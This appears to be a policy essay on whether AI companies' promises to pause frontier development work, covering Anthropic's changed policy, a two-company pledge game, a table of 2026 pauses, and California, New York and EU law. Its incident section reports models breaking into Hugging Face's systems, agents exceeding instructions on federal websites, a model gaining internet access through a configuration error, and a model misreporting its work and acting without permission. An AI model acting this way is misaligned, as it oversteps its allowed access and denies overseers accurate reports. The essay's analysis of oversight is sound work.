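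Anthropic's old policy seems to have affected how much the company spent on safeguards. According to Anthropic, the policy led it to build the filters it now uses against weapons misuse, at a reasonable cost. The harsher criticism, that a promise withdrawn as soon as it becomes burdensome was never a constraint, therefore goes too far. But there is much less evidence that the policy ever affected whether the company would stop. Mowshowitz cites a prediction market on whether the commitments would ever force a pause, which had fallen to about 0%.

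Mowshowitz is right that this change is more than a clarification. Defenders can reply that the promise was always conditional, because version 2 already had a competitor clause, but that clause was an exception. Anthropic can now be the first to pass a critical level without the recommended safeguards, and it has promised to hold back only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are demonstrably careful.

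Critics also expect rivals to weaken their commitments. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that others will copy the weaker promise without the added reporting. The record so far is mixed. Google began to soften its own halt commitment a year before Anthropic's change, so that change did not prompt the move. OpenAI kept its halt clause and paused work on Astra six months after Anthropic's change. Any weakening of safeguards may be more gradual. Chris Painter of METR warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

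Anthropic's appeal to political reality also has a weakness. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, argued that there was no broad political will to slow AI down and that overreaching could do harm. One commenter replied that what frontier companies say about a pause helps determine whether that will exists. A company that publicly calls a pause hopeless makes it somewhat less likely that anyone else will attempt one.

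### The statement of November 2026

These complaints reached a wider audience on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories a rare coalition. They include Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner, and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

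Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the organisers cited the decision in February to drop unilateral commitments to pause. They also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" is unfair to the February change, which the company announced and explained. "Quietly" fits the May 2025 amendment about insiders somewhat better, although Anthropic logged that too.

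The breadth of the coalition shows how much trust Anthropic had lost, but it is weak evidence on whether a company should stop alone. The statement contains no call for a pause, so people who want AI built faster and people who want it halted could both sign.

Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive defended the strategy that the signatories had attacked. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company at the frontier can start a "Race to the Top". He tells recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that being ahead strengthens this influence but also accelerates the whole field.

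Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. But he also wants the industry to slow down. Anthropic had just delayed a training run and, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, paused the general release of new frontier models.

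His recruitment argument is plausible for practices that rivals can easily copy, such as publishing safety research. It is much less plausible for a halt, because a rival would have to value the extra recruits more than several months of progress. Outsiders also cannot check his promise to stop if he changes his mind, since it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

### A game with two companies

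A simple game shows when a promise like the old one can work. Companies A and B each have a model near a critical level and unfinished safeguards, and each must either hold or proceed. In the table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| | B holds | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A proceeds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by holding. If B proceeds, A gets 2 by proceeding and 1 by holding. A therefore does better by proceeding in either case, and so does B. Both proceed and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the situation Anthropic describes.

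Now suppose A binds itself to hold no matter what happens. B still does best by proceeding, so A's result falls from 2 to 1 and B's rises from 2 to 4. Verification alone doesn't help if the companies choose only once, because B would proceed even if it were certain that A was holding.

The game changes if proceeding alone is worth only 2.5. This could be because a company that rushes ahead would also suffer from any disaster it caused. A company that knows its rival is holding now prefers to hold, since 3 is more than 2.5, but if its rival is proceeding, it still prefers to proceed. It is therefore stable for both to hold or for both to proceed, and which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

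If *p* is the probability that the rival is holding, then holding is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), and proceeding is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding is better when *p* is above two-thirds. More generally, if proceeding while the rival holds is worth *T*, holding is better when *p* is above 1/(4 − *T*).

| Value of proceeding alone | Confidence in the rival needed before holding pays |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
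| 2.5 | 67% |
| 2.75 | 80% |
| 3 | 100% |
| 4 | No level is enough |

In this version, two companies that would both rather hold together will still proceed if each thinks the other is 60% likely to hold. If each can verify that the other has stopped, both can hold safely.

An unconditional pledge can work here too. If B can see that A has bound itself to hold, B's best reply is to hold as well. So Anthropic's old promise was not necessarily foolish. Anthropic was betting that its rivals saw enough danger to themselves in going ahead alone. If they didn't, Anthropic would get the worst result.

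### Which game are the companies playing?

One deciding assumption is how much of the harm from a disaster a company counts as its own loss. Suppose proceeding alone is worth 4 to the company if there is no disaster and 0 if there is. With the other payoffs fixed, the chance of disaster has to exceed 25% before proceeding alone is worth less than 3. If the company also counts the harm to everyone else, and so values a disaster at −96, the chance only has to exceed 1%. Two companies can therefore agree about the danger and still be playing different games, because one cares more about harm to outsiders.

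Another question is whether a second company in the race adds to the danger. If it adds a lot, the result when both proceed could fall below 1, and a company would do better to hold even if its rival did not. Anthropic's argument depends on the added danger being small. Kaplan defended staying in the race in a scenario where "we're not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem."

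That is a demanding condition. Suppose a rival racing alone has an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a more careful company would have a 5% chance. If both race and their risks are independent, the total is about 12.6%. For the careful company to leave the world no worse off, its research and example would have to cut the rival's risk from 8% to about 3%. This is possible, particularly if the rival adopts its methods, but the company would have to show that it has that much influence, not just that it is more careful than its rival.

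The figures also depend on whether a lead lasts. If a few months' head start lets a company pull away permanently, for instance because its models speed up its own research, proceeding alone could be worth far more than 4. If rivals usually catch up within a few months, proceeding alone is worth less, and a company also loses less by pausing. The companies' belief that AI may soon automate their research therefore makes pausing harder when the danger is also greatest.

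### What a conditional pledge adds

A conditional pledge is a promise to hold if the rival does. If company A can verify company B's choice before acting, this pledge gives A a payoff of 3 when B holds and 2 when B proceeds. An unconditional pledge gives A 3 when B holds and 1 when B proceeds. If A doesn't know whether B will hold, the unconditional pledge is therefore worth making only when the chance that B holds is above one-half. If B refuses, the conditional pledge leaves A no worse off than making no pledge.

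It can work even in the first game, where proceeding alone is worth 4, if the companies choose repeatedly. Suppose they receive the payoffs monthly and B cheats during a twelve-month hold. If A notices after two months and also proceeds, B gets 4 for two months and 2 for ten, a total of 28, compared with 36 for holding all year. B gains by cheating only if A takes more than six months to notice. But if a hold has a fixed end date, a company could cheat near the end, too late for a response to matter, so it is better to end a hold when the safeguards pass a test.

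The wording of the default also matters. Two companies that each promise to hold until the other proceeds will both start by holding. But if each promises to hold only once the other has shown that it is safe, both can keep proceeding indefinitely while they wait. Anthropic's second condition has this problem, and it also requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all four would do so would be only about 41%.

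A better pledge would name the rivals it covers, start with a joint hold and specify what evidence would end that hold. Outsiders with access to each company could supply the evidence. Amodei has proposed placing evaluators inside companies with access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. This is currently a check on Anthropic, and it would support a joint hold only if its rivals accepted the same access.

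Developers who do not join limit how long even a verified hold among the leading companies can last. If those developers are six months behind, the leaders can hold for about six months before facing the original choice again, and six months is probably too short for the slowest security work.

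## What companies did when safeguards were not ready

Most of the safety delays that AI companies have announced were voluntary. When a model was ready before its safeguards, companies that held back did so in one of three ways:

- **Required halt:** the company stopped because its framework forbade the next step.
- **Voluntary delay:** the company stopped although its framework would have let it continue.
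- **Limited release:** the company gave the model only to selected users, which let it put off deciding whether the safeguards were good enough for everyone else.

A halt rule is tested only when it requires a company to halt. A voluntary delay shows that the company's leaders were willing to wait that time, but they could have chosen not to.

| Case | What the company held back | For how long | Outcome | What ended it |
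|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first Claude, 2022 | Release | More than six months | Voluntary delay, before frameworks existed | Release in March 2023, after ChatGPT |
| OpenAI, open-weight model, July 2025 | Publication of the weights | About three weeks | Voluntary delay | Further safety tests |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General release | No fixed period | Limited release | Planned to last until new safeguards were ready |
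| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Voluntary delay after an incident | Stronger research environments and monitoring |
| OpenAI, Astra, August 2026 | Much of its training and testing | At least 11 days | Required halt | A move to more secure environments |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | Voluntary delay after an incident, though arguably required | Tighter security and no internet access in training |
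| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release | Permanently | Voluntary | Not applicable |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | General release | Two weeks | Limited release | More testing |
| Anthropic, next model, November 2026 | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Voluntary delay | A decision due in January |

The table leaves out restrictions that governments imposed. In June 2026, for example, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026).

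### The one halt that a framework required

OpenAI came closest to publicly invoking a halt rule in August 2026. It found that Astra might have reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused much of the model's training and testing for at least eleven days.

OpenAI reported both the finding and the stop its framework prescribes in response, so this counts in substance as invoking the halt commitment. The case is not clear-cut, because the company called the stop a slowdown and let some jobs continue.

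There is no public record of Anthropic or Google DeepMind stopping training under a halt clause. For almost two and a half years, Anthropic had a rule for pausing training, and it never announced that the rule had applied. Either company could have halted training without announcing it.

OpenAI did not say how much progress it lost because of the pause. At the long-run growth rate used earlier, effective compute rises by about 10% in eleven days, and the company would have lost less than that because some of the work continued.

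### Stops that followed an incident

OpenAI's other training stops in 2026 followed a model's actions rather than a test result. In July, an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training after the attack.

OpenAI stopped again on September 25, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. It paused training hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys for accessing government data, although they gathered only public information. In another case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the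 internet.

Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a different cause: a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Both accounts could be true if the company was dealing with both problems that week, but readers could not have learned which failure stopped the training until a month later.

The dates are also hard to establish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1 after 11 days, which would put the start of the pause around September 20, five days before it was announced. OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training. If Radar Digital's dates are right, training had been running again for about three weeks before OpenAI told the public.

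OpenAI would resume training only once it was "confident that we have additional safeguards". According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the company tightened its security controls and barred internet access during frontier training. An inspector could verify the internet ban, which makes it a better condition for ending a halt than a judgement that the risk is low enough.

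It is unclear whether the framework required the September stop. The framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place while it develops a Critical model. If any of the paused models were at that level, continuing would arguably have broken this rule, because one model had reached the internet from a closed environment, which showed that a safeguard did not work. OpenAI's statement did not mention the framework, but it said the company expected to have to "hit pause" again.

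Three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called this a delay and quoted Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release and would work on the safety of later models instead.

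The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Jain told Zeff that it had become worse in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

Neither fault is a capability level in OpenAI's framework, so the halt rule did not require the company to stop for either one. OpenAI dropped a launch planned for October because its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. This is good evidence that OpenAI's staff can stop a release, but it is not evidence that the thresholds can.

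Given these cases, a company designing a halt procedure should add incidents to its list of triggers. For example, it could promise that if a model gets out of its test environment, the run will stop until engineers have found the cause and someone outside the team has checked the repair.

### Anthropic's restrictions of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced several restrictions. One of them, lasting six weeks, applies to a model that Anthropic had not begun to train. Some news reports confused the restrictions with one another. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release.

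| What Anthropic restricted | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Sale of its current models |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | While it tested the model further and strengthened monitoring and controls | Limited internal use |
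| Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days after training, as an experiment | Capabilities research with older models |

Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that they came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, the teams that advance capabilities.

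Transferring staff to safeguards could matter more than the delay. A hundred people working on safeguards for six weeks contribute between 11 and 12 person-years of work, compared with 100 person-years if they stay for a year.

Amodei explained the pretraining delay as a way "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He cited no incident or critical level, and described the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral.

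Anthropic's policy almost certainly did not require the delay, because it required one only if the company had a clear lead or strong evidence that its rivals were safe. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a clear lead difficult to claim.

The pause on general release looks more like a halt rule in operation. Anthropic delayed some launches because its filters were, as Amodei wrote, "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Earlier, in May 2025, when its security fell short of a requirement just before a launch, the company may have changed the requirement instead of delaying the launch.

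But Anthropic has not published the standard that the filters failed to meet, so when releases resume, outsiders will be unable to tell whether the filters improved or the company lowered the standard. Anthropic could prevent this by publishing the standard now, for instance as the number of hours of expert attack that the filters must withstand.

Anthropic restricted staff use of a model until its monitoring was stronger, as a good response plan would require. The restriction addressed harm that the model itself might cause before release, a danger that frameworks treat lightly. Anthropic did not name the model or say how long the restriction lasted.

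### How six weeks can be both long and short

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. If a company leads its nearest rival by three months, six weeks is half its lead.

By contrast, the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI development might unfold, gives a median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The project believes its model slightly understates the effect.

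Amodei and the AI Futures Project can both be right because they are measuring different things. Amodei is comparing the date of Anthropic's next model with the dates of its rivals' models. The AI Futures Project is estimating when dangerous capabilities arrive, which depends heavily on research, and Anthropic's research did not stop. Its staff can test new methods in small experiments, train existing models further, and use what they learn when the large run starts in January. If algorithms improve at the sixfold annual rate used earlier, the January run will have about 23% more effective compute than the same run would have had in November.

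Anthropic gives up six weeks' use of the new model. If, for illustration, the new model would speed up research by 6% compared with the models staff already have, going without it for 42 days would set research back about two and a half days. The loss would be greater if the new model were a large improvement, or if dangerous capabilities depended more on large training runs than on better methods.

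Neither figure measures the benefit Amodei said he wanted, which was time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. If the security work was six weeks from completion in November, the delay is long enough to finish it, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as before. If the work needs another year, Anthropic will start the run in January nearly as exposed as it would have been in November. Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory, but the announcement set no public test of satisfactory progress.

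The 14-day wait has a larger estimated effect. Lifland projects that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI is accelerating its own development, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they do not independently confirm each other.

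The wait has a larger effect than the pretraining delay because it applies to every new frontier model, and slower research in one generation delays later ones. The effect is still limited because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the slowdown Anthropic offers very small and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near a precipice. He supposes that models will need six more generations once they are improving themselves. Even if research stopped completely during each 14-day wait, the six waits would add up to only 84 days.

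That criticism is fair if the wait is meant to give the world time to solve alignment, but weaker if it is meant to let testers examine a model before it helps build its successor. Two weeks is enough for a focused set of tests, and Lifland also sees value in practising the technique. But the wording leaves room for interpretation. The wait covers models that advance "the frontier of capabilities" and applies only to research aimed at making future models more capable, and Anthropic decides what falls into either category.

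### What the delay cost Anthropic

Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. The company had gone public eleven days earlier, raising $81 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, puts the early rise at about 8%, to $98.85, a week after the shares dipped below their offering price of $83.

One morning's trading cannot show why investors bought. Some may have been reacting to weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. But if investors did judge that the delay would cost little, it is harder for companies to argue that shareholders would punish them for a short pause. The delay is also weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept an expensive one.

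In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause so publicly would be egregious enough for an employee to expose it.

Outsiders with access to the company could settle the question. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access". One of them could compare the planned start date with the actual one and check what the reserved computers were used for in between. Without such a check, the public has only the company's description of its original schedule.

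Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The clearest example dates from before any safety framework existed. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had made such systems famous. By waiting, Anthropic probably lost its best chance to lead the consumer market.

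Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, and sometimes does not, and that in other cases circumstances outsiders cannot see compel its decision. The record supports this view, and its inconsistency is a reason to want a rule.

### Releasing to a few instead of halting

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The company planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering models of this class to everyone.

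Anthropic stated in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had no critical level for cyberattacks, did not require the restriction. As with GPT-6.1 Astra, the halt rule did not cover the danger that most worried the company.

A company that limits a release does not need to halt, because it never reaches the step that requires the missing safeguards. Misuse filters for the general public matter much less if the public has no access. The company can meanwhile earn some revenue, learn how people use the model and help defenders, so companies will usually prefer a limited release to a halt. Where the risk is cyberattacks, a limited release may also be safer than keeping the model entirely private, because it gives defenders a head start. Google also chose a limited release for Gemini 4 Argon.

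A limited release protects only against misuse by people outside the approved group. It does not protect the weights from theft, and it creates new routes to the model, such as the contractor's access that outsiders reportedly used to reach Mythos Preview. It also does not reduce the risks from the company's own use of the model. A lab whose model could automate AI research would face the same risk even if it had no outside customers.

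A limited release also needs a condition for ending it. Opening access after a fixed two weeks gives defenders a head start, but it does not show that the company's filters improved in that time. It would be safer to open access when the filters pass a stated test.

Companies that publish weights have less flexibility, because if one copy leaks, anyone can get the model and the company cannot withdraw it. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's first open-weight language model in years to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He did not set a new date, and said the company could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published the model on August 5, about three weeks after the planned date.

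In some of its testing, OpenAI had imitated an attacker by training the larger version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks. Even after this training, the model did not reach OpenAI's High level. The framework did not require the three-week delay, but the delay was short for checking an irreversible step. OpenAI needed a result of this kind to know whether the High safeguards applied.

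### Releases without a safety report

Companies have also released models on schedule and published the safety evidence late or not at all. The safeguards may have been in place, but the public is already using the model before outsiders can judge whether the framework allowed its release.

OpenAI launched its deep research tool on February 2, 2025, and published the system card on February 25. That card contained the company's early warning about biological threats, so paying users had the tool for about three weeks before the public could read the warning.

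Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. It told critics that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model, and that it would publish a model card once the model was generally available. It published a short card in April. Calling a release experimental is a poor reason to delay the report, because people can misuse the model whatever the company calls the release. Google DeepMind's current rule requires it to assess new models before release, including experimental ones, but does not require it to publish the results by then.

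OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. This is reasonable if the company has already tested a more capable model and put suitable safeguards around it. But in that case, OpenAI could easily publish a one-page comparison of the two models, so that readers would not have to take its word for it.

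xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card on August 20, six weeks later. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had run tests for dangerous capabilities. xAI had not published the results, so nobody outside could see how the model had scored or which safeguards the company had chosen in response.

In all these cases the companies had, or said they had, the information that readers needed. A complete report can take weeks to write, but on the day of release a company could publish one page listing the critical levels it tested for, the results, and the safeguards it had in place. A company that can't provide this information by then isn't ready to release the model.

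## Law and outside checks

If a company's framework forbids further training of a model until its security is ready, and the company keeps training anyway, it could owe up to $1 million per violation in California. The European Commission could fine it far more and require it to withdraw the model from sale. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, could act if the promise had misled customers. But someone would first have to find out, and no American law requires a company to promise a halt.

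| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main duty | Largest penalty | Does it require a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million per violation | Only if the company's framework does |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Much the same, under a state office that can write rules | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Only if the company's framework does |
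| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes for companies that signed the code, if they find the risk unacceptable |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | In force, with an inquiry open since the summer of 2026 | Do not deceive consumers | Usually an order first, then penalties for breaking it | No |

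### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the bill's digest, which CalMatters reproduces. The word "implement" matters most because it turns a voluntary plan into a legal duty.

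The framework must describe the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards for models that reach them, and how the company reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The company sets its own thresholds, and the law has no requirement for a halt rule or provision on when training must stop.

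A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million and it has trained a frontier model, defined as one that used more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Anthropic's chief science officer has written that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer operations. The duties that apply to each frontier model may therefore not cover some of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic itself is still covered if it has trained even one model above that threshold.

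Amendments also weakened the bill considerably before it became law. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith. They also dropped the requirement that companies publish risk assessments for models they use internally. Companies instead send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

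Another amendment removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* explains that employees who suffer retaliation can sue. A contractor who noticed a forbidden training run would have less protection. That is a real loss, since insiders are the most likely to learn of a broken halt rule.

The fine is small for the companies subject to it. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum to count as large, takes in $1 million about every 17 and a half hours. A court might count several violations in one episode, but the law does not specify whether a month of forbidden training is one violation or thirty. If a halt would set a company back by months, the fine alone would not persuade it to stop, but bad publicity or the loss of a government contract might.

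### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came five weeks after it took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke OpenAI's own framework and therefore the law. OpenAI disputed the claim, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

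Once a model is rated High for cyber capability, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before deploying this model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI found no such autonomy in this model, based on its tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

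The Midas Project also pointed out that OpenAI admits it has no definitive measure of long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests, and that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The group argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found the wording unambiguous.

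The complaint is strongest on timing. OpenAI published its interpretation in the safety report released with the model, and whether the release was allowed depended on that interpretation. This timing makes the interpretation hard to distinguish from an exception.

OpenAI also handled two uncertainties in opposite ways. It lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but treated it as High as a precaution. It also lacked a definitive test of autonomy, but concluded that the safeguards were unnecessary. Consistent caution would have meant a "cannot rule out" finding on both. OpenAI can fairly answer that its proxy tests agreed with its experts' judgement and that it had to set a cutoff somewhere.

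The good-faith exemption would probably not settle such a case. It protects a company's statements about its compliance, which are separate from its duty to follow the framework. A court could find that OpenAI broke its own rule even though it misread the rule in good faith.

The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. So the public does not know whether any official examined the complaint. If the office examined it and found no violation, its reasoning would help companies that are writing frameworks.

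### How the law rewards a vague promise

The Midas Project could make this complaint because OpenAI's framework named a specific safeguard at a specific level. If the framework had promised only "appropriate measures" for High models, the group would have had very little basis for a complaint. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", noting that companies may adopt whatever plan they like and may change it.

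A duty to follow one's own plan penalises companies for being precise. One company might promise to stop training if a test team reaches its weights, while another promises to stop if it judges its security inadequate. An inspector could use a single test report to show that the first company had broken its promise, but proving the same of the second would require showing what its leaders believed. A lawyer at the first company would reasonably advise it to copy the second's rule.

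California's law also gives a company that materially changes its framework 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The company could therefore weaken a standard, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. The law would not have prevented an amendment like the one Anthropic made to its security standard a week before releasing Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic and OpenAI have separated their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework. A good argument for this separation is that companies would publish fewer ambitious goals in their voluntary policies if each one could lead to a fine.

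A promise to stop is now enforceable as part of a framework only if it appears in the company's compliance document, or if that document adopts it from the company's separate safety framework. OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its practices, so whether its compliance document adopts the commitments in that framework is open to argument. A reader who wants to know whether a halt rule has legal force therefore first needs to check which document contains it.

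SB 53 gives some protection against abuse of the voluntary document by prohibiting companies from making materially false or misleading statements, anywhere, about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that publicly maintained it would halt at a certain level while secretly training past it would plausibly violate the law, even if the promise were in a voluntary policy. The company would not violate it by withdrawing the promise before training past that level.

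### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in 2025. That version barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is close to a halt rule for release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers amend it. She objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

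The amended law, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, drops the ban on deployment and mostly follows California's law, including its $500 million revenue test. The maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

New York kept some additions of its own, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) groups under incident response, disclosure of ownership, penalties and oversight. The most promising is a new office in the Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). California's Attorney General has to wait for a violation, whereas a rulemaking office could address vagueness directly, for instance by requiring every framework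 to state what would end a halt and how a company would prove that condition was met. Whether New York will use the power that way is unknown, since the law does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

### The European code

The European Union comes closest to requiring a halt. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning severe risks with wide effects. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so the Act covers many models that SB 53 may miss. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

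Under the code, a company works through these steps:

- It defines risk tiers for each severe risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
- It estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that its models have reached so far.
- It judges whether each risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for capability gains after the test, for tests that understate the model, and for safeguards that fail.
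- It proceeds with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable.

Under the code, if a risk is unacceptable or the company can foresee that it soon will be, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it before going further. The code therefore contains both an early warning and a halt rule, and applies them to development. The width of a safety buffer depends on growth, measurement error and the time it takes to build safeguards. The code's safety margin covers the first two, though it gives no numbers for either, and companies could plan for the third from their forecast of the next tier.

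The code also has a weakness, because the company decides how much risk is acceptable. The company sends its framework and its report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, which can question that judgement, but the public may see only summaries. The public in Europe is therefore in much the same position as the public in California, except that in Europe a regulator has the full documents.

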